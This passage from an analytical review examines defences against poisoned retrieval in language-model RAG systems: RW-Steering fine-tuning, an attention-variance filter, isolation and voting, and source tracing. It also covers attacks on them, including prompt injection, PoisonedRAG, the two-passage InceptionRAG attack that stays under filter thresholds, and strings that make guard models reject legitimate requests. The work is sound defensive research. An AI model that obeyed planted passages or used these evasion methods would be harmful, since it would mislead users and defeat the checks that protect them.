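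The original rule suggests the opposite result. It has γ = 1, so the existing cues already account for the whole outcome and the change is zero. By analogy with blocking, if nineteen passages settle a question, a twentieth should have almost no influence. The adapted rule gives rare content a large effect only because γ is below 1.

The adapted rule also depends on which kind of passage was there first, which a prompt doesn't show. With c = 0.2, if we start with twenty good passages and replace ten with bad ones, the rule gives the bad content 89% of the output. If we start with twenty bad passages and replace ten with good ones, the rule gives the bad content 11%, even though both prompts contain the same mixture.

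Wang and colleagues call the analogy approximate. *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives a somewhat different explanation, that rare content has a high α because it stands out and therefore draws more attention. It reports no measurements of attention and concedes that a full computational model is still missing. The idea that rarity raises α isn't part of the original rule. According to Pearce and Bouton, Rescorla and Wagner tied α to a cue's intensity and acknowledged that exposure might change it, but never specified how.

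### Does rare content get too much weight?

Repetition may explain much of the early drop. In the paper's printed examples with 20 passages, the good ones repeat three sentences under different source names, and the bad ones use two sentences that make similar claims. One bad passage among nineteen good ones is 5% of the passages but a quarter of the distinct sentences. With two to seventeen bad passages, bad sentences make up 40% of the distinct ones. That share rises again only when fewer than three good passages remain. A model that largely ignored repetition would therefore show a sharp early drop, a long plateau and perhaps another drop at the end, roughly as Phi-2 did.

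Ignoring repetition is often sensible. Someone who reads nineteen copies of one company's advertisement and one copy of its competitor's has little reason to favour the first company 19 to 1.

The scoring also makes the curve level off, because once an answer repeats a falsehood, more copies of it in the context can't lower the answer's cleanliness score much further. The softmax may also contribute, since Gao and colleagues derived a similar early drop from it without assuming any preference for rare content.

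*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) used only three passages per question and found no sharp drop in accuracy from the first misleading one. GPT-4o had answered 74 of 100 questions correctly without any passages. On those 74, its error rate was 38% with three ordinary Wikipedia passages, 42% when one of the three was misleading, 46% when two were and 57% when all three were. The high error rate without misleading passages suggests that the search often returned poor ones, and each increase amounts to only a few questions. Still, the first misleading passage added 4 percentage points and the third added 11, which is not the pattern we would expect if the first had the largest effect.

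Other experiments show that models do respond to the number of passages. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from a single document as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small models. They also describe an earlier study, *Whose Facts Win?*, in which repetition could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. Each additional copy probably adds influence, but less than the one before. Rare content would then have more than its proportional share of influence, but common content could still outweigh it.

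### Training a model to discount bad passages

Wang and colleagues propose RW-Steering, which fine-tunes the model and so changes its weights. Each training example contains a question, a mixture of passages and a target text. The target lists the numbers of the reliable passages, states that only these may be used, and then gives the reference answer. This trains the model to judge the passages and answer the question in a single output. Wang and colleagues also add examples with at most three bad passages, in varying positions, so that the model learns to answer correctly even if it fails to identify one.

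When the training and test prompts all had three good and two bad passages, ordinary fine-tuning on the answers worked about as well on fake news. But it failed on other mixtures, and sometimes left the model worse than before. Training on every mixture from 0% to 95% fixed much of this. Wang and colleagues object that nobody knows the mixture in real use, and that unbalanced training data could still cause errors.

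They compare RW-Steering with a filter in which the untrained model labels each passage as good or bad and a simple program deletes the bad ones. These are the average scores over all twenty mixtures:

| Model | No protection | Filter | RW-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 55.8 | 61.4 | 76.2 |
| Phi-2 | 62.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 75.3 |

The reported average gain of 39.8% is for the best model, relative to its original score. In the table, Qwen2 gains 20 points, or 36%. Averaging its relative gains over the nineteen mixtures that contain bad passages gives 39%, close to the published figure. The gain is 23% for Phi-2 and 11% for Llama. For these two models, the filter achieves about two thirds of the improvement without any training.

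The advantage looks even smaller in human ratings. Wang and colleagues had people score 100 samples of Gemma-2's answers to the fake-news questions. RW-Steering improved quality by 18 points in GPT-4o's ratings but by 8 in the human ratings, and its lead over the filter fell from 16 points to 5. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the human and GPT-4o ratings generally agreed.

Some of the paper's examples of success are doubtful. In one, the question is whether the survival rate for prostate cancer is higher in the United States than in England. After RW-Steering, Qwen2 correctly picked out the four good passages, which gave rates of 99% for the United States and 84% for England, but then answered that the American rate was not higher. The bad passages had also put the American rate higher, but with different numbers. The instructions for writing the fake-news data called for answers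 that contradict the fake news, so the model may have learned to deny whatever a bad passage claims, even the part that is true. In another example, the model listed passages numbered up to 32 as reliable, though the prompt had only 20.

The models could also have learned to recognise bad passages by superficial signs. In the printed examples with 20 passages, the good ones have labels such as "World Bank" and the bad ones have labels such as "4chan" and "Infowars". Labels in real search results wouldn't separate good passages from bad so neatly, and anyone can put a respectable name on a false passage.

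### New weights or a filter

How well the filter worked depended on whether the untrained model could recognise the bad content. With three good and two bad passages, the filter raised the four models' cleanliness scores from 30–56 to 90–100 on the altered facts, but only from 51–65 to 53–72 on fake news. The models may have already learned many of the original facts, such as an actress's mother tongue, but models this small, all with fewer than three billion parameters, can't easily classify a politician's claim about a budget as true or false. A larger model could label the passages for them, but the paper doesn't test this.

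Training can teach a model a rule that it couldn't infer on its own. For the private data, Wang and colleagues decided that a person's education may be disclosed but working hours may not. RW-Steering raised Qwen2's cleanliness on these questions from 39.6 to 99.6, while the filter reached 71.0. The tuned model also receives the whole context, including good passages that a filter might delete by mistake. *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports that methods which exclude or down-weight unreliable documents lose much of their accuracy as the share of misinformation rises. Its method instead extracts individual facts, including correct ones from otherwise unreliable documents.

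RW-Steering needs labelled examples and access to the weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. Wang and colleagues trained a separate version for each kind of bad content, and a new model would need its own training. An operator can switch off a filter or change its threshold at once, but the tuned model's behaviour is fixed in its weights. If a user asks how many hours someone works and the context gives the number, the training teaches the model to reply "I don't know", even though a payroll office would need the number. Wang and colleagues report no tests of whether the training harmed the models' other abilities.

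*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a way to adjust this suspicion while keeping the language model frozen. Models tend to repeat what they have just read. When the context was wrong, a Qwen and a Llama model correctly answered only 8% and 12% of the questions they could answer without it, even though they were allowed to use their own knowledge. The method therefore has the model first write notes on what it knows about the claims in the context. The model then reads the full context together with the notes and an indication of how reliable each note is, and answers. Two small added components need training only once. The user states how often contexts are likely to be clean, and the method weights answers taken from the context accordingly.

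## One forged passage among ten: filtering by attention variance

RW-Steering retrains the model, so an operator who wants to leave the model unchanged needs another way to deal with bad passages. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, propose one for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from passages fetched by a search tool. If the model's attention is too uneven across the passages, their attention-variance filter removes the passage that gets the most attention. They tested it mainly on sets of ten passages, one of which an attacker had planted.

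### Why a forged passage should stand out

In one test, Choudhary and colleagues asked Llama 2 how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona are complete. The right answer is five, but a planted passage gave the number as three, and Llama 2 answered three. They argue that a few planted passages can control an answer only if they influence it far more than the genuine ones do, and that this influence should be visible in the attention weights.

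If the forged passage determines the answer when the other nine agree on a different one, it has outsized influence almost by definition. This is less clear if most of the others don't mention the number of towers. Whether the influence shows up as attention is an empirical question, and Choudhary and colleagues say explicitly that they use attention only as an approximation that takes little compute, not as a causal measure.

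The first test was a guessing game. The defender gets a clean and a poisoned set of passages for the same question, and guesses that the set with the more uneven attention is the poisoned one. Among attacks that had worked on an undefended model, this guess was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The rate ranged from 41% to 99%, depending on the model, dataset and attack. A filter in real use has a harder task because there is no clean set for comparison.

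### The score and the filter

While a model writes its answer, each new token puts some attention on every token of the prompt. Choudhary and colleagues average these weights over all heads and layers. Write A(i, j) for the average weight that answer token i puts on prompt token j. Then:

score of a passage = sum of A(i, j) over all answer tokens i and the counted tokens j of the passage

normalised score = 100 × score of the passage / sum of the scores of all passages

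The second number is the normalised passage attention score, the percentage of the attention to all passages that goes to this one. With ten passages, the average is always 10%. The score excludes attention to the rest of the prompt, including any attention sink at its start. It can count all the tokens in a passage or only the five or ten that draw the most attention. The second option keeps long passages from scoring high just because they have more tokens.

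The filter then works as follows:

1. The model answers from all the passages, and the filter sorts them by score. Models tend to favour text near the end of a prompt, and sorting is meant to reduce the effect of position.
2. The model reads the sorted passages, and the filter computes new scores and their variance.
3. If the variance is 26.2 or less, the filter stops.
4. If it is higher, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and goes back to step 2, unless it has reached the maximum number of removals.

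The operator sets this maximum to the number of passages an attacker might have planted. It was one in the main tests, so the filter never rescored the remaining nine.

The model must answer once for sorting, again for scoring, and a third time if the filter removes a passage. Choudhary and colleagues write that their use of attention needs no extra runs of the model, but that is true only of a single measurement.

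### What the threshold lets through

Suppose one passage has 30% of the attention and the other nine share the rest equally, with 7.8% each. The variance is (20² + 9 × 2.2²) / 10 = 44, and the filter removes the passage. If two passages have 20% each and the other eight have 7.5%, the variance is (2 × 10² + 8 × 2.5²) / 10 = 25. The filter then keeps both, although together they hold 40% of the attention. (Some software divides by nine instead of ten, which would give 27.8 and put this case just over the threshold.)

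More generally, if m forged passages each have d percentage points more than the average of 10%, and the genuine ones share the rest equally, the variance is:

m · d² / (10 − m)

Setting this equal to 26.2 gives the most attention that the forged passages can draw without triggering the filter.

| Forged passages | Largest share each | Largest share together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
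| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |

Four forged passages could therefore receive about two thirds of the attention and still pass the filter. When Choudhary and colleagues planted four and let the filter remove up to four, the forged passages still succeeded 33% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

They chose the threshold by measuring the variance on clean questions from one dataset with Llama 2, then adding one standard deviation to the mean. If the variances followed a normal distribution, about 16% of clean questions, or one in six, would exceed it. The appendix gives the actual share of clean questions on which the filter removed a passage:

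| Model | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, short answers | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 24% | 36% |

The average is 24%, and the rate is the same for the model and dataset that supplied the threshold. This is probably because clean searches vary in how many passages contain the answer. When only one or two do, attention is uneven even without an attack. Raising the threshold to 40 would still leave an average of 17%.

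Choudhary and colleagues accept these false positives on the grounds that losing one genuine passage out of ten rarely changes the answer, but their own figures suggest that it changes the answer fairly often. In the same six cases, the filter lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points on average. If the removals caused all of this drop, roughly one in five of them turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The sorting step may have caused some of the drop.

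### Results with Google and Wikipedia passages

The tests used five models, all old by now: Mistral-7B, Llama 2, Llama-3.1-8B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o's attention weights aren't public, the filter used those of Mistral-7B instead. The tests drew 100 questions from each of four datasets: the two versions of RealtimeQA (about the news), Natural Questions (real Google queries), and HotpotQA (meant to require facts from several passages).

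The two main attacks are prompt injection, in which the planted passage instructs the model to give a particular answer, and PoisonedRAG, in which the planted passage is false text that a language model wrote to support the wrong answer.

Choudhary and colleagues compared the filter with a defence from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which isolates the passages and combines keywords from the separate answers. The table averages the results over models, datasets and the two attacks. The Google rows cover all five models, but the Wikipedia rows cover only three.

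| Passages from | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | 62.5% | 42.4% | 26.4% |
| Google | Filter, all tokens | 58.5% | 54.7% | 7.0% |
| Google | Filter, top five tokens | 59.1% | 54.0% | 8.3% |
| Google | Isolation with keywords | 55.3% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Wikipedia | None | 47.5% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| Wikipedia | Filter, all tokens | 47.3% | 34.4% | 22.9% |
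| Wikipedia | Filter, top five tokens | 39.5% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia | Isolation with keywords | 47.9% | 43.0% | 14.1% |

With Google passages, the filter prevents most of the attacks and lowers clean accuracy by about four points, or 6% of the original level. In the worst undefended case, prompt injection succeeded against Llama 2 on 88.2% of questions, and the filter with all tokens reduced this to 5%. The filter removed the forged passage in 86% of the attacks that had worked on undefended Mistral and Llama 2 models.

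Choudhary and colleagues report average success rates of 6.6%, 6.0% and 4.8% for the three Google datasets. These figures match the best of the three token settings for each model and attack, but an operator couldn't know in advance which setting would be best. Counting all tokens every time gives 7.5%, 6.7% and 7.0%.

The choice matters more with Wikipedia passages, where no single setting works well on both measures. Counting all tokens hardly affects clean accuracy but lets nearly a quarter of the attacks through. Counting the top five halves that rate but lowers clean accuracy by eight points, and by as many as 16 for Mistral on Natural Questions. The all-token results for Mistral and Llama 2 are also suspicious, because their clean accuracies are identical to those without a defence on both datasets. That would be surprising if the filter removed passages as often as it did with Google.

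The filter worked poorly on DeepSeek-R1. When it counted the top five tokens, the success rate of prompt injection on RealtimeQA's short-answer questions fell only from 50% to 26%, and that of PoisonedRAG rose from 17% to 20%. Counting all tokens lowered both rates to about 10%, but prompt injection still succeeded 19% of the time on Natural Questions. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so most of the measured attention may come from the reasoning rather than the answer.

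With the filter, Llama-3.1 also did badly on multiple-choice questions, with 42% and 36% accuracy under the two attacks, compared with 61% and 58% with isolation. The model seems to have had trouble with the format, since it got only 44% of these questions right with no attack or defence. The filter isn't the main cause, as it reduced the attacks' success to 3% and 6%. It failed more clearly against another attack, CorruptRAG. When the filter counted all tokens, it reduced that attack's success against Llama 2 on RealtimeQA's short-answer questions only from 63% to 39%.

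### Other reasons why the forged passage draws attention

In successful attacks, the most attended token in the forged passage received about three to six times as much attention as the most attended token in a genuine passage. In the Sagrada Família example, the tokens "3" and "6" stood out. But the forged passages also differ from the genuine ones in ways other than being false.

One difference is length. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text twice in each PoisonedRAG passage to simulate a strong attacker. These passages average about 390 characters and the genuine ones about 190. If attention were proportional to length, a forged passage would receive 18% of it instead of 10%. That alone gives a variance of only about 8, so length helps the filter but can't fully explain why it works. Choudhary and colleagues' claim that length doesn't explain the filter's effectiveness is more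 convincing for the prompt injections, which are about as long as the genuine passages or shorter.

A forged passage also answers the exact question, whereas a search result often covers only the general topic. A true passage written the same way might draw just as much attention. Alparslan's experiment on tables included a control like this, where the copied rows kept their correct labels. Choudhary and colleagues report no such control.

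In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar concentration of attention in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced two of five Wikipedia documents with PoisonedRAG texts and trained a simple classifier on measures of how attention was distributed. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed by hijacking attention. But the classifier also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, so concentrated attention isn't enough to make an attack succeed. It detected successful attacks at a higher rate, which suggests that concentrated attention and success are related. Ren and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the answer changed with it, or include a control with true texts written to answer the question.

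Reading attention may not be necessary to detect these texts. The headline figures require the model to answer each question ten times. With one answer, attention-based detection had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.88, while asking Qwen2.5-7B to detect the poisoning gave 0.79 to 0.85. Some other models, including the much larger Qwen3-30B, did little better than chance when asked.

### When the assumptions fail

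Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions that the filter depends on. The most fragile is that the genuine passages agree on the correct answer and at least two of them support it. If only one passage contains the answer, that passage will probably draw most of the attention, and the filter may remove it.

The filter can remove a correct passage even when there is no attacker. Suppose a government agency got a new director yesterday. One news report names her, and nine older pages name her predecessor. If the model answers correctly, it probably relies on the news report, so the filter cannot distinguish the report from a forgery. If the filter removes it, the model gives the old name. The filter removed a passage from 36% of the clean sets in Natural Questions, which may contain many questions with only one useful passage.

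Another assumption is that the attacker controls fewer than half of the passages. Any defence that relies on agreement among passages needs this limit, but the limit isn't sufficient for this one. As the calculation above shows, even two forged passages can share the attention so that neither stands out enough.

The operator must also be able to read attention weights, either from the model itself or from a substitute. Filtering with Mistral's attention weights lowered GPT-4o's clean accuracy by 6.3 points on average, close to the 5.7 points that Mistral lost. The substitute was less reliable against prompt injection on Natural Questions, where attacks succeeded 11% of the time with GPT-4o and 6% with Mistral.

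Finally, the attacker must want a particular answer, so that the forged passage contains words that match it. A passage that changes the tone of a reply or gets the model to reveal private data might not contain such words, and nobody has tested the filter on these attacks.

Choudhary and colleagues also built adaptive attacks and tried them on 20 questions per dataset, favouring questions on which ordinary attacks had worked. The success rate averaged 22% and reached 35%, or seven questions out of 20. Each forged passage took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours of computing on average, and the attacker needed full access to the model and the exact text of the other passages. The researchers therefore regard these attacks as an extreme case and not a practical threat. Five hours of computing could still be worthwhile for an attacker if many people ask the same question, such as which product to buy.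 *InceptionRAG* (2026) tests a later attack against the filter.

### Filters based on wording or relevance

A much simpler filter measures the perplexity of each passage, which is how poorly a language model predicts its wording, and removes the passage with the highest score. Choudhary and colleagues tested this filter and a warning in the prompt that some passages might be misleading. They also tried removing the passage that a separate search model, ColBERTv2, ranked as most relevant to the question. The table gives average attack success rates for Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-4o with Google passages. RAG Paradox is another attack that plants false text.

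| Defence | Prompt injection | PoisonedRAG | RAG Paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 35% |
| Warning in the prompt | 39% | 18% | 34% |
| Remove the passage with the highest perplexity | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove the most relevant passage | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Attention-variance filter, all tokens | 8% | 7% | 4% |

The perplexity filter stopped many prompt injections, probably because an instruction is unexpected in the middle of search results. It did nothing against false text written by a language model, since such text is fluent. A genuine passage then often has the highest perplexity, and removing it leaves fewer genuine passages to counter the forged one. However, *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* reports that even a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of at least 0.9 on the texts of earlier attacks.

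The perplexity of the model's answer is no better as a warning sign. Ren and colleagues found that poisoned answers had lower perplexity than clean ones, although conflicting passages might be expected to make a model less certain. When the researchers repeated the question, the poisoned answers also varied less than the clean ones.

Removing the most relevant passage worked about as well as the attention filter against PoisonedRAG and better against prompt injection, which repeats the question word for word. So for these two attacks, much of what the attention filter detects may be a close match to the question. The attention filter was clearly better only against RAG Paradox. But the relevance method removes a passage from every set, clean or not, and Choudhary and colleagues don't report how much this lowers accuracy on clean sets.

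### Isolating the passages

Xiang and colleagues built a keyword version of isolation, in which the model answers the question from each of the ten passages separately or replies that it doesn't know. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. If all ten answers contain information, the software keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least two of them. The model then answers the question using only the remaining keywords.

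Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and nine passages lead to the answer "Everest" while a forged one leads to "Fuji". "Fuji" counts only once, however often the forged passage repeats it, so it is dropped. A second version combines next-token probabilities instead of keywords. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, which again limits a forged passage's effect.

These limits make some answers provably safe. For multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues use a simple majority vote. If the leading answer is more than one vote ahead among the nine genuine passages, one forged passage can't change the result, whatever it contains. This guaranteed a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, and the keyword and token versions did so for 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The attention-variance filter has no comparable guarantee.

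Choudhary and colleagues criticise isolation for using more computation, lowering clean accuracy and failing on questions that need several passages. They estimate that isolating ten passages takes ten times the computation of an ordinary answer. Xiang and colleagues measured only 1.16 to 3.65 times the running time, because each run reads one passage instead of ten.

The loss of accuracy depends on the implementation. With Mistral on RealtimeQA's short-answer questions, Xiang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 71% for the keyword version, but Choudhary and colleagues measured 56%. On the multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues reached 81% with the majority vote. Choudhary and colleagues used the keyword version on those questions too and got 58%, which understates how accurate isolation can be.

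Isolation should struggle when an answer requires facts from two passages, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test such questions. Choudhary and colleagues write that on HotpotQA the answers from each passage alone are always "I don't know". Yet in their results without an attack, isolation with keywords answered 49% of these questions correctly, averaged over three models, compared with 44% for the undefended models, so the models must have answered many of them from a single passage or from memory. The claim that the attention filter lets fewer attacks through than isolation in all six HotpotQA comparisons depends on picking the best token setting for each one. With all tokens, the filter does so in three of the six.

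The two defences work well together. When Choudhary and colleagues applied the attention filter first and the keyword version to the remaining passages, the average attack success rate fell to 1.2%. Accuracy under attack was 59%, compared with 61% for the filter alone and 56% for isolation alone in the same test.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each passage, but it then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model reads those passages in full rather than reduced to keywords. If two groups are equally large, the method chooses the one the search engine ranked higher.

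The benefit is greatest for long answers. Shen and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write short biographies from ten passages, with a prompt injection in the last one. GPT-4o rated the results at 18.5 out of 100 without a defence, 51.9 with the keyword version of isolation and 72.1 with the new method. But a method that keeps the largest consistent group would also reject a correct passage that contradicts the others, such as the only report that names the agency's new director.

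*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model reads all the passages in one prompt but can't pass information between them through attention. It reports better results under attack than with ordinary attention. This is more direct evidence that attention contributes to the damage than a correlation between attention and attacks, because only the attention changes while the text stays the same. However, the paper concerns attention between passages, not how much attention each passage receives from the answer.

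### Tracing an answer by removing sources

An operator can also measure influence directly by removing parts of the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, developed a way to do this with fewer runs than the leave-one-out test needs. Their method, ContextCite, removes a random half or so of the sources, usually sentences, and computes the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. After repeating this, often just 32 times, it fits a simple formula to the results:

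ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d

Here d is the number of sources, and vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't. The constant b is the value with no sources, and the weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of source i. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, so 32 runs can be enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Random removal also helps when an attacker plants the same false passage twice, a case that leave-one-out can miss. Random removal deletes both copies in about a quarter of the runs, so if either copy alone is enough to produce the wrong answer, the formula assigns each about half of their joint effect.

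In tests with prompt injections, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with average attention, which the attention-variance filter uses. Average attention did nearly as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, so the filter might not work on every model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that in ordinary question answering and summarisation, only a few sources usually had a noticeable effect on a given statement, even when the context was long. This weakens the case for the filter, because influence is often concentrated even without an attack, especially when the sources don't repeat one another. To detect attacks, the researchers flag the highest-ranked sources for a person to inspect.

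Later methods adapt this kind of tracing to longer contexts. *TracLLM* (2025) includes tests with 50 retrieved texts and five planted ones per question. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) return to attention weights in *AttnTrace* and report that it is faster and more accurate than earlier methods. Such methods are most useful after someone has noticed a suspicious answer and wants to trace its source. A filter, by contrast, must decide on every query, when most contexts are clean and nobody yet knows whether the answer is wrong.

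## Attacks written against the filters, and isolation as an alternative

A filter can find a forged passage only if the passage leaves a trace, such as an unusual share of the model's attention. *InceptionRAG* describes an attack meant to leave very little trace and tests it against five filters. In each test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, answered a question using ten passages, two of which the attacker had planted.

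### Five filters and what they read

Each of the five filters looks for a different sign:

- The attention-variance filter removes a passage that draws far more attention than the others.
- FilterRAG removes passages with an unusually high density of words from the question.
- RAGForensics has a language model judge whether each passage is likely to cause a wrong answer.
- The contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another.
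- RAGDefender removes passages that closely resemble one another, on the theory that forgeries come in groups.

The table shows attack success rates. The last column gives the average over the same three datasets for PoisonedRAG, the older attack that plants plain false text. MS MARCO consists of questions that people typed into the search engine Bing.

| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG, average |
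|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| Attention variance | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% | 34.1% |
| FilterRAG | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% | 17.3% |
| RAGForensics | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 10.3% |
| Contradiction check | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% | 44.9% |
| RAGDefender | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% | 7.0% |

An ordinary forgery states the wrong answer in a single passage. In this attack, the model reaches the wrong answer only by combining the two planted passages. Neither looks like a false answer by itself, so a judge that examines passages one at a time has little reason to reject either, and neither states an answer that the genuine passages could contradict. The two passages can also share the model's attention, and as calculated earlier, two passages out of ten can each draw 20% of it without triggering the attention-variance filter. RAGDefender did best on two of the three datasets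 and second best on the other, probably because two passages that a model can combine tend to resemble each other.

The new attack's advantage over PoisonedRAG is greatest against RAGForensics, which stopped about 80% of PoisonedRAG's otherwise successful attacks but only about 40% of the new attack's. The contradiction check was already weak against PoisonedRAG.

The attacker in these tests could query the system up to 25 times per question and adjust the planted text after a failure. Without that adjustment, and with no filter in place, the attack succeeded on 50%, 65% and 22% of questions in the three datasets. The attack took about 42 calls to the model per question and no access to its weights, which is still much less demanding than the adaptive attacks that Choudhary and colleagues built against their own filter, which took hours of computing per passage and full access to the model.

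*InceptionRAG* also concludes that larger models are more vulnerable because they reason better. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time with Llama-2-7B and 88% with Gemini. But the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo (80%) was nearly as vulnerable as Grok 4 Fast (84%). The attack works only if the model can connect the two passages, but beyond that point these figures show little effect of better reasoning.

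Some filters may have done well in published tests because the planted passages contained the user's question, which attackers can easily leave out. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) point out that PoisonedRAG's code puts the question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. When they deleted only the question, the search tool still retrieved 93% of the passages, but the share that the filter RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used passages that contained the question.

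### Turning a filter against true evidence

An attacker can also defeat a filter by making true evidence look suspect, so that the filter deletes it. Suppose two of ten passages give the right answer, three planted ones agree on a wrong answer, and five don't mention the subject. A contradiction check that keeps the largest consistent group will keep the three planted passages and the five neutral ones, and delete the two that are right. The attention-variance filter has a similar weakness when only one genuine passage contains the answer. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that if there is one true passage and one forged one, no defence of this kind can tell which is which without outside information.

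Kumar and Sahaym list blocking honest documents as a possible goal for an attacker. Few measurements exist of attacks designed to make a retrieval filter do this, but filters have also removed honest documents in some ordinary tests. When Kumar and Sahaym ran their own version of the contradiction check on Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question, it removed 46% of the genuine passages and only 6.5% of the planted ones. On medical questions, it removed 18.5% of the genuine passages and none of the planted ones. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls a minority of the passages, which was often untrue in these tests, so the results don't refute the guarantee, but they show what can happen when an operator relies on the filter outside its assumptions.

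A filter can also prevent a system from answering even when it works as intended. TrustRAG, which removes clusters of similar passages, removed 99% of the planted ones when Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five search results. But for 86 of the 100 questions, the planted passages had already pushed every genuine one out of the top five. The filter left the model with no passages for 84 questions, so an attacker who only wanted to prevent an answer would have succeeded on those questions.

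Deliberate attacks of this kind have been measured mainly on guard models, which screen requests for unsafe content before they reach a chatbot. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes strings of about 30 characters that look harmless but made Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of legitimate requests. The attacker needs the guard model's weights and a way to insert the string into the user's requests, for instance by tampering with a template in the user's software. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes harmless pictures altered so slightly that people wouldn't notice. Four guard models rejected requests containing these pictures 78% to 84% of the time, whatever the user asked about them. This attack also requires the guard model's weights, but the attacker can post the pictures online and wait for people to use them.

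These results apply only partly to retrieval filters. In both experiments, the attacker altered part of the request that the guard model rejected. Someone who wants a filter to delete a newspaper's report usually can't edit the report, so they have to make it look odd by planting other passages around it.

### How many alarms are real

Even without an attacker who wants false alarms, most alarms will be false if poisoning is rare. Suppose 1% of contexts are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 contexts, 100 are poisoned and the filter catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. In general, with p for the share of poisoned contexts, c for the share of those that the filter catches, and f for the share of clean contexts that it flags:

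share of alarms that are real = p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · f)

| Clean contexts flagged | Real alarms if 1% are poisoned | Real alarms if 0.1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 8% |
| 5% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 24% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The 24% in the last row is the average rate at which the attention-variance filter removed a passage from clean sets. The 5% is also realistic. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that several combined defences flagged 5.7% of clean retrieved contexts, mostly because legitimate text, such as technical documentation, contained phrases that looked like instructions.

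A detector's error rate can differ greatly from one kind of text to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a test of detectors on the outputs that tools return to AI agents. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Errors also accumulate when a filter checks passages one by one. If it wrongly flags 5% of genuine passages, and its mistakes are independent, it will remove at least one passage from 40% of clean sets of ten.

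The harm from false alarms depends on how often they spoil an answer. A rough estimate for the attention-variance filter is one spoiled answer for every five removals, so the 495 false alarms would spoil about 99 answers. That is more than the filter would save, even if all 90 of the attacks it caught would otherwise have succeeded. The filter could still be worth using, because an answer chosen by an attacker may do far more damage than an ordinary mistake.

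The share of poisoned contexts also varies by question. An attacker who wants to promote a particular medicine will plant passages about that medicine and leave most other subjects alone. If half of the contexts for one question are poisoned, 95% of the alarms for that question are real. An operator who can guess which questions attract attackers could therefore filter those strictly and the rest lightly.

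Many evaluations don't report enough for an operator to make these calculations. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. The comparison in *InceptionRAG* also leaves out how many genuine passages the five filters removed.

### A writer that never sees the documents

Isolation doesn't require identifying forged passages before the model processes them. *InceptionRAG* proposes HODOR, which uses the same kind of majority vote over single passages as Xiang and colleagues. The model processes each passage separately, so it can't combine the two planted ones. HODOR consistently lowered the attack success rate, but it also markedly lowered accuracy on questions that require facts from several genuine passages, because it 
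prevents the model from combining those too.

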